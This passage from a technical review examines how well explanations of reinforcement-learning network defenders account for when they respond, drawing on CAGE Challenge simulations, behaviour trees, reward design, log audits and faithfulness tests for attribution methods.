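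In the main test, the attacker starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random step between 10 and 30. Few other experiments with cyber defenders include an important change whose timing the defender can't predict.

| Defender | Average total reward against the switching attacker |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, winner of CAGE Challenge 2 | −32.03 |
| Behaviour tree that detects the switch itself | −19.56 |
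| Behaviour tree that the simulator tells about the switch | −17.84 |

The behaviour tree cut the losses by 39%, but this is weak evidence about readability because CardiffUni's defender couldn't respond to the switch. It identifies the attacker in the first few steps and then keeps the same strategy. A neural defender that could change strategy midway would have been a fairer comparison. The 1.7-point difference between the two behaviour trees is more informative about timing, because it measures the combined loss from detecting the switch late or wrongly. The paper doesn't report how many steps detection took.

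The behaviour tree did slightly worse than CardiffUni against attackers that never switch. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to the overhead of running the tree. That seems unlikely because the simulator waits for the defender's move. Differences in the trained networks or the decoy rule are a more plausible cause.

An operator can watch the behaviour tree run and see when it changes strategy or places a decoy. If the defender starts behaving differently at step 23, the tree shows that this happened because the detector's classification of the attacker changed from Meander to B-line. It does not show why the classification changed at step 23 rather than step 20, or why the defender investigates for another step instead of restoring a server, because neural networks make those decisions. Foley and colleagues' controller, which counts the machines that the attacker has scanned, is much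 less flexible, but the timing of its decision is fully readable. The 2024 paper describes the behaviour tree as explainable but does not test whether it helps anyone understand the defender.

### Later behaviour trees

A 2025 version added a check on whether the current observation resembles the training data. It also has a "safe action" node, which corresponds to "restore" in the simulator, according to *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026). An operator can therefore identify one trigger for a response, an unfamiliar situation, but would still need to know how the check measures familiarity.

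The 2026 paper adds nodes that infer the attacker's most recent action. One network compares two consecutive observations, accounting for the defender's own action, and produces a code for the attacker's action. Another network must use that code to predict the second observation, which forces the code to capture the attacker's contribution. Further training links the codes to named actions and targets, using labels that only the simulator can supply.

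The nodes identified the attacker's action and the target machine correctly 95% of the time against B-line, 78% against Meander and 84% against the switching attacker. Identifying only the section of the network was easier, and accuracy was at least 95% against all three attackers.

A prediction that the attacker has just exploited a server would be an excellent reason to use "remove" at once, before the attacker gains root access. But Samaddar and colleagues leave training defenders with these predictions to future work. For now, the predictions describe what the attacker did, which may or may not be what prompted the defender's response. The paper also gives no reward scores against neural defenders, though it reports that the network was compromised at administrator level in 903 of 10,000 steps against B-line and 82 against Meander. These figures reflect how long intruders kept control,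 but without another defender to compare them with, it is hard to tell whether the responses were quick.

A third paper, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), instead uses a behaviour tree to reward an attacker for its progress during training, and the defenders remain neural. One of them, KEEP, scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. Its score fell to −894.1 against an attacker that had learned to flood machines with traffic and to break in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. Retraining raised the score to −39.7. A good score against the two standard attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well a defender copes with new techniques, whether or not its structure is readable.

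### Rewarding a policy for its explanations

*DeepXplain* keeps the neural network and changes what it learns. The defender builds a graph of recent activity on an organisation's network, linking processes, files and connections. It estimates which stage the attack has reached and then chooses a measure. Training maximises

usual reward − 0.1 × mismatch + 0.05 × confidence

The mismatch is the difference between two profiles. One shows how sensitive the chosen action is to each number in the network's internal memory. The other shows which of those numbers should matter, judging by the parts of the graph that support the predicted attack stage. Penalizing this mismatch pushes the policy to rely on the same evidence as the stage prediction.

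Confidence is a weighted sum:

confidence = 0.4 × graph coverage + 0.2 × concentration in time + 0.4 × similarity of the two profiles

Graph coverage is the share of the total importance that the explanation keeps. The software selects enough of the graph to keep at least 90% of that importance, so this term appears to contribute about 0.36 or more almost automatically. The similarity term rewards the same agreement that the mismatch term encourages.

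Concentration in time is the most questionable part for explaining when a defender acts. It is highest when a single past moment accounts for the predicted attack stage, and zero when all moments matter equally. In an earlier example, eight mildly suspicious readings together made the gateway defender act, and no single reading accounted for most of the decision. A training signal that favours concentrated evidence could discourage the defender from accumulating evidence slowly like this, or make its explanations misleading when it does.

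The experiments used a test network with scripted attacks and harmless background activity, and the results are averages over ten runs. Adding the explanation terms raised the defender's success rate from 84.7% to 89.6%, where success meant stopping the attack before it reached critical stages such as stealing data. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, rose from 0.887 to 0.915. Removing the mismatch term lowered it to 0.900, and removing the confidence term lowered it to 0.910.

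The paper also reports "responsiveness", which at the third time-step was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the original defender, and at the fifth was 0.96, compared with 0.93. This suggests faster reactions early in an attack, but the paper gives no formula for responsiveness, so the figures can't be converted into steps of delay. It also doesn't report how often the defender disrupted a healthy network.

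To test whether the explanations were true, the researchers removed the parts of the input that each explanation identified and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. The resulting fidelity score was 0.79, compared with 0.62 when they explained the original defender after training. This is better evidence than the rise in explanation confidence from 0.71 to 0.86, because training rewarded that confidence directly. But it doesn't test the timing of the response, because the scores for past moments concern the predicted attack stage, and a defender could identify the stage correctly and still respond far too late. The researchers also didn't test the explanations on people.

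### Requiring evidence before a response

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents C-MADF, a system that restricts which actions the defender can take. It uses past records to estimate which events cause which others, then turns the result into a map of an investigation, with stages such as alert, evidence gathering and containment. At each stage, the software assigns zero probability to any action the map rules out, so the defender can't go straight from the first alert to containment, however confident its network is.

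This truthfully explains why the defender did not contain the attack earlier, because the map prevents containment until the defender has completed a required step. But it explains only the earliest moment containment was possible. Once containment is allowed, neural networks decide whether to do it immediately or three steps later.

Two networks share that decision. One earns its reward mainly by stopping threats, and the other by opposing disruptive measures that lack evidence. (The paper calls the cautious one the "Red-Team" policy, but it does not represent the attacker.) A person takes over if the two disagree too much, or if a number called the explainability-transparency score falls below a set level:

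score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The three weights add up to 1. Clarity is high when a few inputs dominate the explanation and small changes in the input don't reorder the preferred actions. Completeness is high when the defender has encountered many similar situations, and confidence is high when its estimates vary little and the two networks agree. Clarity and completeness partly conflict, because completeness also rises when the explanation draws on a wider range of inputs. Most of the components of these scores measure how certain or familiar a decision is. Only one, how well a simple linear approximation fits the network's values, has much to do with whether an explanation is true.

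Another problem is that the published procedure calculates the score only after the software has simulated or carried out the action. If the software has already blocked the gateway, a low score alerts the operator too late to prevent the interruption. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the score influences training. The score is part of the learning objective in one passage but affects only execution and escalation in another.

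On a public collection of network traffic labelled as attack or harmless, C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three intrusion detectors, and caught 96.1% of attacks. That 1.8% rate rose to 59.4% without the causal model and 21.2% without the cautious network. These differences are large, but they show only how well the system sorts records into two groups. The data contain no defended episodes in which a late response lets the intruder spread, so the experiment can't measure delay.

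The paper proves that a gate of this kind never increases the rate of disruptive false alarms, because it can only veto actions. For the same reason, it can't make any particular response earlier. At step 2 of the gateway example, a rule that required one more reading before blocking would lose about 2 points on average. The delay might still be worthwhile if the designers had overestimated how reliable the alerts were.

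On whether the explanations are true, the paper reports that the score is high when the evidence is strong and the two networks agree. The score is calculated partly from that agreement, so this result was partly guaranteed. The researchers did not change the evidence to see whether the explanations still held, and they acknowledge that tests with human operators are still needed.

### Should a readable model replace the network?

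In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations of unreadable models when the stakes are high. She reasons that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, especially when the inputs already have clear meanings. She proposes that organisations should not use an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

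Alert counts and access levels have clear meanings, so network defence looks like a favourable case for her argument. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof that certain questions about why a model made a decision can be answered efficiently for decision trees but, as far as anyone knows, not for neural networks with several layers.

Researchers who keep the neural network usually justify it by performance. Mern and colleagues note that many learning methods depend on neural networks to work well, and *DeepXplain* and C-MADF both build their explanations around a neural network. The strength of this argument depends on how much less reward a readable policy achieves.

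| Readable policy | Task | Reward compared with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Belief thresholds | Blocking the gateway | About equal |
| Tree of future actions (Mern and colleagues) | Vaccine planning | 1.6% worse |
| 64-node program (Kohler and colleagues) | Eight Atari games | Equal or better on six |
| Small tree programs (Kohler and colleagues) | Four simulated robots | Equal on two, failed on two |
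| Behaviour tree with neural parts (Potteiger and colleagues) | CAGE Challenge 2, unchanging attackers | Slightly worse |

The losses are mostly small, which supports Rudin's view, but they can be severe, as with the robots. The threshold rule is the only fully readable policy in the table that defends a network, and its decision is much simpler than those a defender faces in CAGE Challenge 2. None of these studies copies a neural-network defender from CAGE Challenge 2 into an ordinary decision tree and compares their scores.

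Size is another difficulty. Kohler and colleagues object that VIPER's trees can have too many rules to count as interpretable. The defenders in the 2024 behaviour-tree study choose among 52 actions, and a decision tree that could recommend all of them would need at least 103 nodes, too many to take in at a glance. But to understand one response, an operator only has to follow one path, which might involve six or seven tests if the tree is well balanced.

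Readable parts can also make a defender harder or easier to update. When Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against the new attacker, they left out CardiffUni's defender because its hand-written rule for choosing a strategy didn't fit their training method. But an expert can correct a readable rule directly. Kohler and colleagues edited their Atari programs to fix agents that had learned the wrong goal.

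A tree that copies the network can earn nearly as much reward without explaining the network's timing. With perfect foresight, the gateway defender would earn about 112.5 points per episode. In the worked example, a tree that blocked one step later than the network would lose about 2 points on average, or 2%. The tree would look excellent on total reward alone, but it would be wrong about when the network blocks, which is what the operator asked. If the tree itself controls the gateway, this problem disappears because the tree's own rule determines the timing.

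A defender can use readable rules for some decisions and neural networks for others. In Mohammadi Ruzbahani's chemical plant, a readable threshold for when to gather evidence worked well alongside a trained rule for the specific action. A network defender could similarly use a threshold on its belief to decide when to respond and a neural network to choose which machine to restore. The behaviour trees in CybORG do roughly the reverse, making the order of the checks readable and leaving most of the timing to neural networks.

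## What do logs of trained defenders show about when they act?

Researchers can study when a defender responds without interpreting its neural network. They run the defender in a simulator, which tracks the true state of every machine, including those where the attacker hasn't been noticed, and log each action alongside that state. Over thousands of episodes, the log shows how soon the defender responds to a break-in and how often it responds when there hasn't been one.

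### Turning a log into events

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied CardiffUni's winning defender and Mindrake's third-place defender from CAGE Challenge 2. They reran the official evaluation of both defenders, with 1,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations of attacker and episode length.

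The official script saves each side's actions and the episode's total reward. It can show that the defender restored a server at step 12, but not whether the attacker was on that server. Claypoole and colleagues therefore changed the script to save the true state of 12 machines before every move by the defender. They could then match each action to the state of its target before and after the step. A made-up extract for one server might look like this:

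| Step | Attacker's access before | Defender's action | Attacker's action | Attacker's access after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | Remove | Exploit | User |
| 12 | User | Restore | Escalate (fails) | None |

The extract contains one intrusion, which the defender cleared at its first opportunity. The defender also used a removal once when there was nothing to remove, and a restore once when a removal would have worked at a smaller penalty. Claypoole and colleagues counted events like these over all the episodes, and the decoys on each machine when the attacker tried to exploit it.

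### Fast responses and wasted ones

The defender usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps of the exploit according to the paper's abstract, or within "a few" according to its main text. In individual episodes, it restored a server immediately after a break-in on the subnet with the supporting servers. This pattern roughly explains to an operator why the defender acted when it did, since the attacker had exploited that server one step earlier.

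The log also shows that both defenders did nothing at nearly every step against the inactive attacker, so their perfect scores there did not hide many needless decoys or removals. Against the two active attackers, they acted at every step, even when there was no new break-in. At those steps, CardiffUni's defender mostly used removals and Mindrake's mostly used decoys.

About 56% of the CardiffUni defender's actions were removals, but only roughly one removal in 200 targeted a machine where the attacker had user access, the only case in which a removal can succeed. Removals of this kind made up 0.26% of all the CardiffUni defender's actions and 0.12% of Mindrake's. A removal carries no penalty, so training gave the CardiffUni defender little reason to stop making them. The most likely explanation for any particular removal is that the defender had nothing more urgent to do.

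Kiely and colleagues had earlier compared the defenders by the share of each type of action, and described their top-ranked agent as analysing machines and removing the attacker before it could escalate. They also found that this agent used fewer decoys and more removals in longer episodes, and took this as growing reliance on finding and removing the attacker. The agent's mix of actions matches CardiffUni's. If it is the same defender, the log suggests instead that removals were mostly a way to fill turns once the useful decoys were in place. Kiely and colleagues did warn that action shares, without the state of the network, could not establish whether two strategies were alike.

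Restores were much better targeted. Between 65% and 70% of them were on machines where the attacker had only user access. Claypoole and colleagues count these as wasteful, because a removal would have worked without the 1-point penalty. But these restores were also early, because they came before the attacker escalated its access, which it can do on its next move.

Calling these restores wasteful depends partly on hindsight, because Claypoole and colleagues judged each one by the true state, which the defender may not have known. About a fifth to a quarter of successful exploits gave the attacker root access immediately, and a removal fails against root access. Suppose the defender can't tell which kind of access the attacker has on a server. Restoring loses 1 point. Trying a removal first loses nothing if it works, but loses 2 points if it fails, one for another step of root access and one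 for the restore that follows. With a one-in-four chance of failure, trying a removal first loses half a point on average, so it looks better than restoring. But restoring is better if the extra step of root access leads to more than 2 further points of damage on average, which is equivalent to a one-in-five chance of disrupting the operational server. Restoring at once could therefore have been reasonable given what the defender knew, even when the true state shows that a removal would have worked.

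Decoys are even harder to judge by delay, because they have to be in place before the break-in. By the time Meander, the exploring attacker, reached the supporting servers, Mindrake's defender had typically put two or more decoys on the attacker's target. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given root access directly. The timing was effective, but a defender that placed decoys whenever nothing else was happening would produce the same log as one that anticipated the attack.

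### Acting promptly and acting for a good reason

Two ratios separate these ideas:

promptness = intrusions cleared within two steps / all intrusions

precision = responses aimed at a machine the attacker held / all responses

A defender that constantly cleaned every machine would have perfect promptness but very low precision, and its speed wouldn't show whether it had noticed the attack. Even high precision doesn't prove that the evidence caused the response, since the attacker's predictable route could explain both. But low precision is a strong sign that many responses had some other cause.

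Intrusions followed similar patterns against CardiffUni's and Mindrake's defenders, although one defender relied on removals and the other on decoys. Delay therefore can't show which strategy a defender follows, let alone why it acted at a particular step.

### When the best policy needs no timing

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders that clean almost constantly. They used Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which the machines form a line. The attacker enters at a fixed machine, attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds unless a decoy stops it. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy.

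Bates and colleagues varied the reward, the number of machines (2 to 50) and which side moves first in each step. For every combination, they trained 25 defenders with PPO and tested each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

Because the rewards differed, they needed a separate score to compare the defenders. They counted the compromised machines after the first side's move and again at the end of the step, and took the larger number. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores one straight away, the score for that step is 3, although only two machines are compromised when it ends. Lower scores are better. The table gives averages over all network sizes:

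| Reward at each step | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| −1 if every machine is compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |
| Both of the above | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |

When the attacker moved first, defenders that earned a point for a clean network restored a machine in all 100 steps, including those in which the attacker did nothing. Their score of 0.90 is the best possible, because in nine steps out of ten the attacker takes one machine and loses it before the step ends. When the defender moved first, those trained only to keep the network clean placed a decoy in more than 99 steps out of 100. In both cases the defender responded as fast as the simulator allows,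 but it did the same thing in almost every step, so there is little to explain about why it acted at any particular moment.

Random order breaks this habit. The first mover is random at the start of each episode, and the order then reverses at every step, so the attacker gets two moves in a row and then the defender gets two.

A defender that can only scan and restore cannot avoid some harm, and the amount can be calculated. After the attacker's two moves, the attacker holds an average of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 machines. The defender's two moves clear them, and the attacker's next move takes 0.9. Averaging 1.8 and 0.9 gives 1.35, compared with 0.90 when the attacker always moves first. On a network of ten machines, the best defenders without decoys scored 1.34.

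The much larger rise in the table comes mainly from failed training on big networks. With 50 machines and decoys available, defenders rewarded only for a clean network averaged 27 compromised machines in random order. The best of the 25 defenders averaged 0.94, so a good policy existed, but training often failed to find it. On networks of ten machines, the overall average was 0.99.

Random turn order made PPO defenders worse under every reward, but it was not always the hardest setting for DQN, a form of deep Q-learning. DQN defenders rewarded only for a clean network did worse when they moved first (2.12) than in random order (1.42). Bates and colleagues still recommend random order as the default test, since a real attacker doesn't wait for its turn.

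The order of moves also affects the measured delay. Claypoole and colleagues say the defender moves first in each step of CAGE Challenge 2, while Bates and colleagues say the attacker does. As long as the sides alternate, these descriptions differ mainly in where one step ends and the next begins, but that can change a measured delay by one step. This matters when the usual delay is only one or two steps.

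### How the reward moves the response

Bates and colleagues also trained defenders against the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE Challenge 2 simulator. One group learned from the challenge's standard reward. Another earned 1 point for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet, and no points otherwise.

| Average per 100-step episode | Standard reward | Reward for containment |
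|---|---|---|
| Restores, all machines | 85.6 | 66.3 |
| Restores on user machines | 16.3 | 62.9 |
| Restores on supporting servers | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Root access gained on user machines | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Root access gained on supporting servers | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward restored machines more often than those trained on the other reward, even though the standard reward deducts a point for each restore. They mostly fought the attacker on the supporting servers, while the other group intervened earlier on the attacker's route, among the user machines. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the penalties in the standard reward, under which restoring a user machine loses as many points as leaving an attacker there for ten steps. Comparing logs from the two rewards therefore shows that the first group acted later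 partly because of how the designers set the penalties.

Acting earlier also had a drawback. Disruptions of the operational server were rare in both groups, but about nine times as common with the containment reward. The overall difference in compromised machines was small (1.29 against 1.41), and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Neither group defended especially well, so a strong defender may behave differently. The standard-reward defenders lost about 99 points per episode by the challenge's own scoring, while the top entry in the original contest lost about 14 against the same attacker.

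### What a CAGE Challenge 4 score measures

CAGE Challenge 4 replaced the single defender with a team of five and gave actions durations, such as five steps for a restore and three for a removal. The score is the average total reward over 500-step episodes, with deductions for users' lost work, unreachable services and successful disruption.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the challenge in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* by rerunning KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two leading defenders whose code is public. They found that the simulator silently discards any order given to a defender that is still busy with its previous action. If the order is a restore, the team still loses a point. Both defenders normally check whether they are busy before they choose an action.

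When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, the agent's average score fell from −136 to −282, but the actions it carried out were identical at every step of all 100 test episodes. The same defence with the same timing can therefore receive scores that differ by 146 points.

The penalty for restores also affects ordinary comparisons between defenders. It accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses, although the challenge's published reward tables don't list it. With their checks on, the two defenders were 51 points apart, and 40 of those points came from KEEP ordering more restores. KEEP could be acting too readily, but the total can't show whether any particular restore came too early, too late or on the wrong machine.

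KEEP can also behave differently in two runs of the same scenario, because it draws each action at random from the probabilities its network produces. Rice and colleagues attribute 89% of the variation in its score between episodes to these draws and their consequences, with a confidence interval from 72% to nearly 100%. Averages over 100 episodes still have a standard error of about 6 points, more than the gap between the top two entries on the official leaderboard.

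KEEP's performance depends on the randomness in its choices. When Rice and colleagues made it always take its most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552. An explanation that mentions only the most probable action at each step would therefore describe a much worse defender than the one that ran.

### Reading a decision from the log

The official record from CAGE Challenge 4 doesn't supply the information missing from the score. It contains the defenders' observations and completed actions but not the true state or the reward at each step. A discarded order appears as "sleep", so an analyst would mistake an attempt to act for a decision to wait. A restore appears when it finishes, four steps after it began, so the analyst has to explain it using the evidence available at the start.

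Rice and colleagues built a logging tool that records the true state. They counted a restore as correct if the attacker was on the machine just before the restore finished. 46% of KEEP's restores were correct. Averaged over time, the attacker was present on only 19% of the machines KEEP could have chosen, so KEEP did much better than chance. Only 24% of its removals were correct, which is little better than picking machines at random.

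They then checked whether KEEP had received an alert about the machine since its last restore or removal. By that standard, 72% of the restores were justified. At least 26% of the restores must therefore have followed an alert on a machine that the attacker did not hold when the restore finished. Some of these may have been reasonable responses to false alarms, which the challenge's simulated users can trigger.

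But the looser standard is little help in explaining when the defender acts, because an alert counts until someone cleans the machine. An alert that is 200 steps old could explain a restore at any of those steps equally well. The method may also overstate the share, because it counts some reports of the defender's own last action as evidence.

Small logging errors can reverse such results. At first, Rice and colleagues read the true state after each restore. The attacker was gone by then, so every successful restore looked like a mistake and KEEP's measured precision was below 1%. The same error is unlikely to explain CardiffUni's tiny share of useful removals, because Claypoole and colleagues saved the state before each action. Their log also shows the attacker on most of the machines the defenders restored.

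The audit also includes a limited test of stale decisions. A scripted supervisor that could see the true state ordered restores in addition to the defenders' own actions, against a more aggressive attacker. In one version, the supervisor chose a target while the defender was busy and delivered the order as soon as the defender was free; in the other, it waited until the defender was free to choose. Using the older choices made no detectable difference with KEEP but lost about 30 points with H-MARL Expert. Because both versions delivered orders when the defender was free, the test measures how quickly a choice of target goes out of date, not the effect of responding later.

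### Where the simulators fall short

In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender can take only one action per step for the whole network. If the attacker is on two machines, the defender has to deal with one of them later, and the log shows a delay caused by this limit rather than by how the defender judged the evidence. The network is also small, and its machines vary little.

The scripted attackers waste moves that a human would put to use. In the study by Claypoole and colleagues, about 40% of their service scans targeted machines they had already scanned, and 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain root access were on machines where they already had it. They also kept repeating exploits that had failed. Every wasted move gives the defender more time, so clearing an intrusion in one or two steps may be easier against these attackers than on a real network. CAGE Challenge 4 adds more varied networks,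 false alarms and stealthier attacks, but its standard attacker still follows fixed probabilities.

The need for the network's true state is the hardest limit to remove. Bates and colleagues note that their count of compromised machines relies on information unavailable in production, where defenders see only part of the network and attackers interfere with the evidence. They recommend the count only for training and evaluation. An operator on a real network could calculate KEEP's 72% from alerts and a list of actions, but not its 46%, which requires the true state.

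## How can an explanation be checked, and does it hold for a new kind of attack?

Rice and colleagues could tell whether KEEP's restores were correct only because the simulator recorded where the attacker was. An explanation is easier to check in one respect, because it is about the policy, which researchers can run again on the same observation, on an altered one, or from an earlier step. They can do much of this even for a defender on a real network, where nobody knows the attacker's position.

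### Agreement with the policy

The usual test for a surrogate counts how often it chooses the same action as the policy it imitates. *ReShap* (2026), which fits readable models to game-playing agents, uses this formula:

agreement = steps where surrogate and policy choose the same action / all steps tested

There is no accepted threshold for how accurate an explanation must be. *xSRL* (2024) explains an agent with a graph that predicts its actions. In the best result, the predictions matched the agent's actions at 63.4% of steps, and that agent was not under attack. The paper presents this result as effective, although the graph was wrong at more than one step in three.

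A much higher figure can hide a worse failure. Suppose researchers record 100 episodes of a neural network guarding the gateway. Each episode ends when the network blocks the gateway, after 100 steps on average, so the recordings contain 10,000 steps and 100 blocks. The researchers then give a surrogate the same observations:

| | Surrogate waits | Surrogate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Network waits | 9,880 | 20 |
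| Network blocks | 80 | 20 |

The surrogate agrees with the network on 9,900 of the 10,000 steps, or 99%, but it reproduces only 20 of the 100 blocks. A surrogate that never blocked anything would also score 99%. For four out of five blocks, an operator who asked why the network had blocked would get an explanation based on a surrogate that would have waited.

Researchers therefore need to report agreement separately for the steps where the policy intervenes. Here the surrogate reproduces 20% of the network's interventions, and 50% of the surrogate's interventions match the network's. To judge timing, researchers also need the number of steps between the network's response and the surrogate's. The recordings don't show this delay for the 80 missed blocks, because each recording stops when the network blocks. The surrogate might have blocked 30 seconds later or never. To find out which, researchers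 would have to continue the simulation with the surrogate in control.

Which actions count as interventions depends on the defender. CardiffUni's defender filled its spare turns with removals, so counting every removal as an intervention would recreate the same problem. Counting only its restores would be more informative.

### Removing the cited evidence

An attribution names the evidence behind an action, so researchers can test it by removing that evidence:

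effect of the evidence = probability of the action with it − probability without it

If removing the inputs that an explanation treats as important has a large effect, the result supports the explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the reverse test, in which researchers remove inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant and expect little to change.

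Infidelity is a stricter measure because it also checks the size of the effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula, which amounts to:

infidelity = average of (change the scores predict − change observed)²

A lower result is better, but it depends on what the testers remove. In the earlier example, two alerts together raised the probability of blocking from 0.02 to 0.90. The table shows how far that probability falls when testers remove one or both alerts.

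| Alert removed | Observed fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Program | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.40 |

If the testers remove one alert at a time, the ablation scores have an infidelity of 0, which is perfect, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.068. If they also remove both alerts together and count all three cases equally, the Shapley values do better, with an infidelity of 0.045 compared with 0.090 for the ablation scores. The policy and the scores are the same in both tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports a similar problem in image classification, where some methods do well when testers remove the most important inputs first and badly when they remove the least important first.

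Removing part of the input can also create an observation that never occurred in the policy's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that a faithful attribution's scores predict the effect of altering the input, and that training included inputs altered in that way. The second condition is hard to meet in CAGE Challenge 2. Its 52-bit observation has about 4.5 quadrillion possible values, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) reports that only a small subset of them can occur. Clearing a few bits could easily produce an observation that describes an impossible network state. A safer test would rerun the simulator without the event that caused the alert.

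A method may pass a test without showing which explanation is right. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the location with the highest attribution score changed the decision in about half of the steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well on this test but gave different explanations of the decisions. The effects were much smaller in networks with random weights, which shows that the scores depend on what the network has learned, but not which of the three explanations is right.

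### Changing the step

For an explanation that cites a particular moment, researchers alter the action at that moment and let the episode continue:

effect of the step = average reward with the original action − average reward with the altered action

StateMask's replays with random actions were a test of this kind. For "why now?", it is useful to replay the episode with the agent acting either one step earlier or one step later. In the worked example with two suspicious readings, blocking a step earlier loses about 55 points on average, and waiting a step longer loses about 2. Since both changes reduce the reward, they support the claim that the agent blocked at the right time. The averages must include cases with no intruder, or the replay will repeat the hindsight error found in the chemical plant.

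This test shows that the timing was good, but not why the policy acted then. A defender that blocked at every fiftieth step, regardless of the alerts, would sometimes block at the best moment and pass. Removing the suspicious readings would reveal this flaw, because the defender would still block. Checking an explanation of timing therefore requires both tests.

### Small changes in the input

An explanation that changes completely when one alert count rises from 200 to 201 is hard to trust. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, measure this with "relative input stability":

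instability = largest value, over nearby inputs, of (relative change in the explanation / relative change in the input)

A lower value is not always better. An explanation that always attributed the agent's action to severe alerts would be perfectly stable but often wrong. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly near a threshold, because the gateway defender waits at a belief of 0.74 and acts at 0.76. Testers could avoid penalising such changes by comparing only nearby inputs that lead to the same action.

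Because each test has gaps, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers report a sanity check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses of their method. Its checklist covers attributions in general, so it does not include separate results on interventions.

### Which methods pass?

Xiong and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on four games whose states, like a network defender's, consist of named values. One test set the inputs a method rated most important to zero and counted how many of the agent's decisions stayed the same. Another did this with the inputs rated least important. A good method should score low on the first test and high on the second.

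TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, came first in seven of these eight comparisons. It fits a collection of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and calculates Shapley values for the trees. But when the researchers added slight noise to the inputs instead of setting them to zero, another method, TabularLIME, came first in four of eight comparisons. TabularLIME had failed the zeroing test on the pole-balancing game Cart Pole, where zeroing the inputs it rated important changed fewer decisions than zeroing those it rated unimportant.

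Of the four games, Flappy Bird is the most like network defence, because the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. TabularSHAP was the only method that ranked the inputs sensibly in this game. For the other six methods, hiding the inputs ranked as important left 54% to 63% of decisions unchanged, compared with 47% to 57% for those ranked as unimportant. DeepSHAP gave the most stable explanations in this game but still failed this test, so a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

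TabularSHAP's success should give an operator only limited reassurance, because the scores combine all steps and don't show how well it explains the flaps. The imbalance between actions is also far milder than in the gateway example, which has 99 waits for every block.

In a fighting game described in the same paper, an attribution helped explain why computer-controlled players were using a skill one step later than experts would. TabularSHAP's scores for the missed step pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers found that a software bug was setting this input wrongly. The players learned the correct timing after the engineers fixed the bug, which is better evidence for the explanation than a high score would be.

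*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark based on this kind of evidence. An AI coding agent would use one explanation method to try to repair a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent, and would be scored on how well the repaired agent performs. For comparison, another coding agent would attempt the repair without any explanation method. The planned faults include a sensor that reads too high and conditions that differ from training. The benchmark has no results yet, but the paper cites earlier studies of language models in which explanation tools often did no better than a baseline without them.

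Written explanations have done poorly so far. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested them on three agents with different goals in the survival game Crafter. A language model read each explanation and made five predictions from it, such as "if this changed, the agent would do that". The researchers then made each change and ran the agent. When a language model without special safeguards wrote the explanations, only 14% of the predictions were correct, although the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. The best existing approach, a dashboard of standard explanation tools, reached 20%.

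Kim and colleagues' own system, FAX, scored 46%. It drafts an explanation, splits it into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the situation and running the agent, and removes or rewrites those that fail. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without these tests gave 18%. FAX had some advantage because the benchmark also scores explanations by editing situations. FAX scored lowest, at 35%, on questions about what would change the agent's behaviour. One of these, "When will the model sleep?", resembles an operator's question about timing.

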